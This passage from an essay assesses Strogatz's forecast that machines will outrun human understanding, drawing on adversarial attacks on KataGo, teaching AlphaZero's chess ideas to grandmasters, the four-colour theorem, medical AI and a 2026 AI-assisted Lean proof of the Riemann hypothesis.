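Go provides a more striking example. Players take turns placing stones, and capture an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by much the same method as AlphaZero. The new program learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one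 move before the capture.

The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million simulations for each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

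KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers. One of them used a larger ring to beat the strengthened KataGo of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. Neither nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender nor switching to a different type of neural network removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn.

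The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The attackers could practise for as long as they liked against an opponent that never learned from its losses, and a human champion who couldn't learn from losses might have weaknesses too. KataGo also isn't AlphaZero, although Wang and colleagues cite similar work in which an attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games with 800 simulations a move. But a beginner who has had the ring explained once can watch out for it in any size or shape. KataGo saw many examples and still learned to defend mainly against the particular rings it had met, so it hadn't learned the general principle of when stones are safe.

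Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots, so that opponent doesn't exploit its mistakes. Strogatz thought self-play made AlphaZero's knowledge deeper than Stockfish's, but in Go it may also explain why the knowledge failed so suddenly.

### Passing the knowledge on

Strogatz writes that AlphaZero seems to have discovered important principles but "can't share that understanding with us." Schut and colleagues tested how far this was true by trying to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters: Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024.

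The researchers first searched the network for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI program that didn't yet know the idea it represented, and if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining idea, they picked positions where it mattered most.

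One such position shows how subtle the ideas were. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to e3. The pawn move slightly weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

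Each grandmaster first solved 12 or 16 puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally attempted a new set based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
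| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the four players went from 13 right out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging for a small experiment, but one player solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set may also have been easier, and there was no control group, since all four players saw AlphaZero's lines between the sets. They might have improved just by learning to expect slow, strange-looking moves. At least one idea, about playing for space while behind in material, wasn't conveyed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first set and missed it in the second.

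Some grandmasters who answered wrongly seemed able to find AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it. Schut and colleagues noticed that grandmasters often mentioned the move in their written comments on the final set and then chose another. They suspect that familiar habits got in the way. Coaches teach players to control the centre, develop their pieces and get the king to safety, whereas AlphaZero never learned such rules and seems freer to set those aims aside when a position requires something else. This partly supports Strogatz's contrast between taught and self-taught players as a point about flexibility, but it doesn't show that the taught players lack understanding.

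Strogatz was right that AlphaZero could not share its ideas by itself. People wrote the method that found the ideas, people selected the examples, and the grandmasters had to work out the ideas from moves alone. But AlphaZero's inability to explain itself doesn't rule out the other abilities. Strogatz remarks in the Quanta Magazine podcast that his own intelligence is a black box even to him.

His "Not yet, at least" also held up well, since five years later researchers had extracted some of AlphaZero's knowledge from its network and taught it to human players. It is harder to say how much of the rest people could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that another program could learn from examples, and the grandmasters never saw the others.

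## The forecast that machines would outrun human understanding

It took a research team, Schut and colleagues, to recover a few of AlphaZero's ideas and teach them to four grandmasters. Strogatz expected scientists to have the same difficulty learning from far stronger machines, and eventually to fall behind. His forecast involves three different achievements: finding an answer, checking it and understanding why it holds.

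Odd numbers give a small example. Someone might notice that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 all give square numbers. The identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² proves that the pattern always holds. A drawing shows why. Adding an L-shaped border to a square of dots makes the next square, and each border needs the next odd number of dots.

### The four-colour theorem

Strogatz gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a result that has been checked but not explained. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

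Appel and Haken started by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour, and picked one with the fewest countries. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, removing that country would leave a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the missing country. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed, largely by hand, that any such smallest map must contain at least one of these arrangements. They then used the computer to work through the possible colourings around each arrangement and show that none of the arrangements could occur in such a map, so no map needs a fifth colour.

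Mathematicians complained that nobody could check the computer's part by hand and that the proof didn't explain why the number should be four. Later work answered the first complaint. Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified from start to finish. The second complaint still stands, since the proof remains a very long list of cases.

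Strogatz had used the theorem before, in "The End of Insight", his answer to the website Edge's 2006 question about dangerous ideas. He worried there that mathematicians were increasingly learning what is true without learning why. He also cited cellular automata, simple programs whose behaviour can be so hard to predict that the only option is to run them and watch. "Mathematics becomes a spectator sport," he wrote, and he expected physics and biology to follow.

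Strogatz had made the gloomy half of his 2018 forecast twelve years before the essay, so AlphaZero did not lead him to it. AlphaZero seems to have added the hopeful half, in which machines give people insight before they outrun human understanding.

### The medical examples

The essay's two medical programs support the forecast less than they appear to. De Fauw and colleagues, at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, tested theirs on eye scans from 997 patients. It misjudged how urgently the patient needed a specialist in 5.5% of cases. The two best of the eight experts, working from the same scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8%, so Strogatz's "comparable" is fair here. But one of the program's networks mapped the tissues and fluid in the eye, and a second made its recommendation from that map, which a doctor could inspect. The program therefore fits poorly with the essay's complaint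 that such programs cannot show their reasons.

Titano and colleagues, at Mount Sinai in New York, built the program that read head scans. It took 1.2 seconds per scan, compared with 177 seconds for doctors, which is the source of the essay's "150 times faster." The essay overstates the program's accuracy. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who reviewed medical AI for *Nature Medicine* in January 2019, judged it less accurate than the doctors. The program was meant to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, a task in which speed can make up for some false alarms.

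A program that matches doctors on a test doesn't necessarily replace them. In their interview for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell reminded Strogatz that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiologists' work within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists.

### Dawn, then dusk

In the forecast, AlphaInfinity first gives people explanatory proofs and later becomes an oracle whose answers they cannot explain. Strogatz suggests that people may eventually stop minding this. Anthony Picciano, who writes on education and technology at the City University of New York, agreed with the forecast in 2018.

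Some scientists may already have stopped caring whether AI adds to human understanding. Mitchell recalled asking a conference panel whether AI's advances in weather prediction, genetics and cosmology would do so, and the reply was, "Why should we care about that?"

### The Riemann hypothesis

The closest thing to an oracle's pronouncement came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the standard estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which for a million is 1,000. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,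 which encodes the primes. He proposed that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein compiled all of it and confirmed that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran the proof through a second, independently written checker and found no errors. People still had to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how volunteers did that by reading the definitions.

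The proof was therefore found and checked within days, but it was not fully understood. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Two other proofs show that the three achievements don't always come together. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. People could read it, but it was wrong. McBurnett reports that about ninety volunteers and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. In the other case, understanding came first. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's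 Last Theorem in the 1990s, long before dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of it in eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who holds a grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

### What mathematicians have learned from it

Mathematicians did not learn much from the fact that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that almost nobody had thought it false. The proof turns hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" into theorems, but most mathematicians had hoped to find new ideas in it.

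They have at least the outline of one. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes five times at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 20 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

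Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), shows where this idea fits. A zero to the right of the critical line, with real part β greater than 1/2, would make certain sums over the primes swing by about x^β. The chains of theta lifts produce combinations of such sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) over long stretches, for any small ε. This rules out the zero, and the zeta function's symmetry then excludes zeros to the left of the line. Number theorists know the second half of this argument well, and the difficulty is in establishing the x^(1/2 + 9ε) bound.

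By early December several people had tried to make the proof shorter or more readable:

| Date | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean archive | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses from which the ceiling would follow |
| 25 November | Lean rewrite by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a readable edition | nothing |
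| By 30 November | Jimmie Adriazola's account, drafted by Claude | 73 pages | steps that it lists as taken on trust |
| 2 December | Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* | a short paper | the arithmetic bound behind the ceiling |

The complete versions are all code. Every version in ordinary mathematical prose assumes something without proving it, and Rubinstein and Holtz both assume the ceiling. So mathematicians can explain why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they cannot yet explain in prose why the ceiling holds.

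This is nearly the reverse of what Strogatz predicted. He expected beautiful, explanatory proofs first and an oracle later, but oracle-like answers came before anything like AlphaInfinity's proofs. An expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to McBurnett, the mathematician Terence Tao has called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed" because it explains trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly.

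But the Riemann proof is also a poor example of machines outrunning human understanding. The four-colour proof was unsatisfying because its computer part contained thousands of similar checks and few ideas. The Riemann proof seems to contain ideas from across modern number theory, more than any one person has mastered, but people can work on that. Sernau's team cut the code to less than a two-hundredth of its length in five days, and much of the original length was unnecessary. Alpöge's note put a prose version at over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and that the real one was 60,000. Two weeks of confusion about a proof of this size is little evidence of what people can eventually understand.

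The pace of research is a better argument for Strogatz's forecast. OpenAI released hundreds of papers on a single day in October. Someone with enough time might understand each one, but mathematicians could still fall further behind every month. Before anyone could fully explain the Riemann method, Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had extended it within ten days to whole families of related functions, assuming three published theorems.

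Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37" moment in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The name refers to a move AlphaGo played in 2016 that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. The comparison fits the shock of the proof better than the understanding of it, because Go professionals could study a single move on a familiar board and see what it had achieved by the end of the game.

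In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians shouldn't call the result a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. Their definition captures what is missing, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. If mathematicians adopted it, they would need another word for an argument that establishes a theorem beyond reasonable doubt but that nobody understands. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has a more practical proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants universities to give a compelling new explanation the kind of credit they have given to a new proof.

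### An AI result that people could use

One AI result from earlier in 2026 comes much closer to the dawn of insight that Strogatz forecast. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and pushing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Paul Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only barely faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1 + ε) for every positive ε. In May an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

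A week later, people used the ideas in that construction to settle another question, about how many different sums and how many different products pairs of numbers from a set produce, when a number may pair with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that for a large set, at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the set's size. The new work showed that this is false too. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described the episode in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and called it a sign of the golden age he hopes for.

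The mathematicians did something new with the machine's idea, which they could hardly have done if they had only accepted its answer. That is better evidence of insight than elegance would be. Strogatz told Mitchell that if a person had made such a connection between distant fields, mathematicians would have considered it "an aesthetic high point". He added that a system that knows everything already published might sometimes find a connection by luck.

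### Learning from people

Unlike AlphaZero, these systems are language models trained on human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, observed that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit-distance conjecture. The Riemann proof also relies on tools that number theorists built over decades. This may make the machines' proofs easier for people to understand, since specialists already know many of the concepts they use.

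AlphaZero's closest successor in mathematics is AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects AlphaProof's proofs, much as the rules of chess determine who has won a game. A network proposes steps, a search decides which to pursue, and training makes the steps that led to accepted proofs more likely. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal, though it needed up to three days for a problem. However, AlphaProof began with a language model trained on human text and practised on problems that people had written.

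No one knows whether a machine could do without that inheritance. Kontorovich credits Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, with popularising the question under the name "MathZero". The question is whether a program given the rules of logic but no library of human mathematics, and left to train by itself, would ever find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Chess makes this much easier, because every game ends in a result that the program can learn from. In mathematics, a program can use the rules of logic to check whether a proof is valid, but those rules don't determine which theorems are worth proving. A program could derive true statements like 7 + 5 = 12 forever. People have spent thousands of years choosing which questions to pursue, and current systems rely on those choices. Strogatz imagined AlphaInfinity as a descendant of a program that had taught itself everything, but no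 such program exists yet for mathematics.

### Strogatz in July 2026, and the replies

Strogatz returned to the forecast in July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof. He predicted to the physicist Janna Levin, his co-host on Quanta Magazine's podcast, a "glorious golden age of science" over the next five, ten or fifteen years, with discoveries by AIs and by people working with them. He also said he believed in his heart that people would "very soon" no longer be at the cutting edge. He admitted he might be wrong, perhaps because machines lack bodies and social lives, but expected engineers to solve such problems before long. He thought people would run out of things to do in pure mathematics sooner than in applied mathematics, which takes more of its questions from the world.

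Strogatz keeps the two stages of his 2018 forecast but now has them overlap, so people may lose the lead in discovery while they are still learning a great deal. He is also more accepting of the outcome. At school he discovered things in mathematics that were new to him but already known to others, and he thinks people may have to settle for discoveries of that kind.

Levin replied that discovering something and understanding it are different. In her view, a supercomputer's string of symbols does not count as a discovery until someone puts it in a form people can understand. The Riemann proof fits her description well, since it left people with a lot of work to do. But by her argument, people keep a role only while they are needed to do the explaining. At the congress three days later, Strogatz said he expected machines to become better at explaining too, and at choosing interesting questions.

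Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, asked for evidence. He argued that current systems improve at anything for which they have enough examples, whereas a research student trains for situations unlike any seen before. The Riemann proof weakens this argument because nobody had an example of such a proof to learn from, but it doesn't refute it, since Alpöge guided Claude for months and chose the setting in which the method worked. Vakil worried more that governments and universities would use AI as a pretext to cut research and teaching, and that students would get answers without learning to think. Both could reduce human understanding long before machines exceed it.

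Kontorovich expected AI companies to lose interest in mathematics once theorems stopped being good advertising, and to leave mathematicians with excellent tools. Strogatz thought this possible. The results of October and November suggest that it had not happened yet. Kontorovich also argued that someone always pays for the electricity, so machines will be used only for what people value. That gives people a say in which problems machines work on, but doesn't guarantee that they will understand the results.

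Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study doubted that proof was ever the centre of mathematics. He compared his own work to storytelling, in which he explores a landscape and looks for an account of it that will interest his colleagues. He would expect people to carry on even if machines could do all this. As a new graduate student he had met people who were much better at mathematics than he thought he would ever be, and he was still happy to spend his life on it. This doesn't refute Strogatz's prediction, but it makes it much less discouraging. Strogatz had told Levin something similar about tennis and chess, which he still enjoys without being the best.
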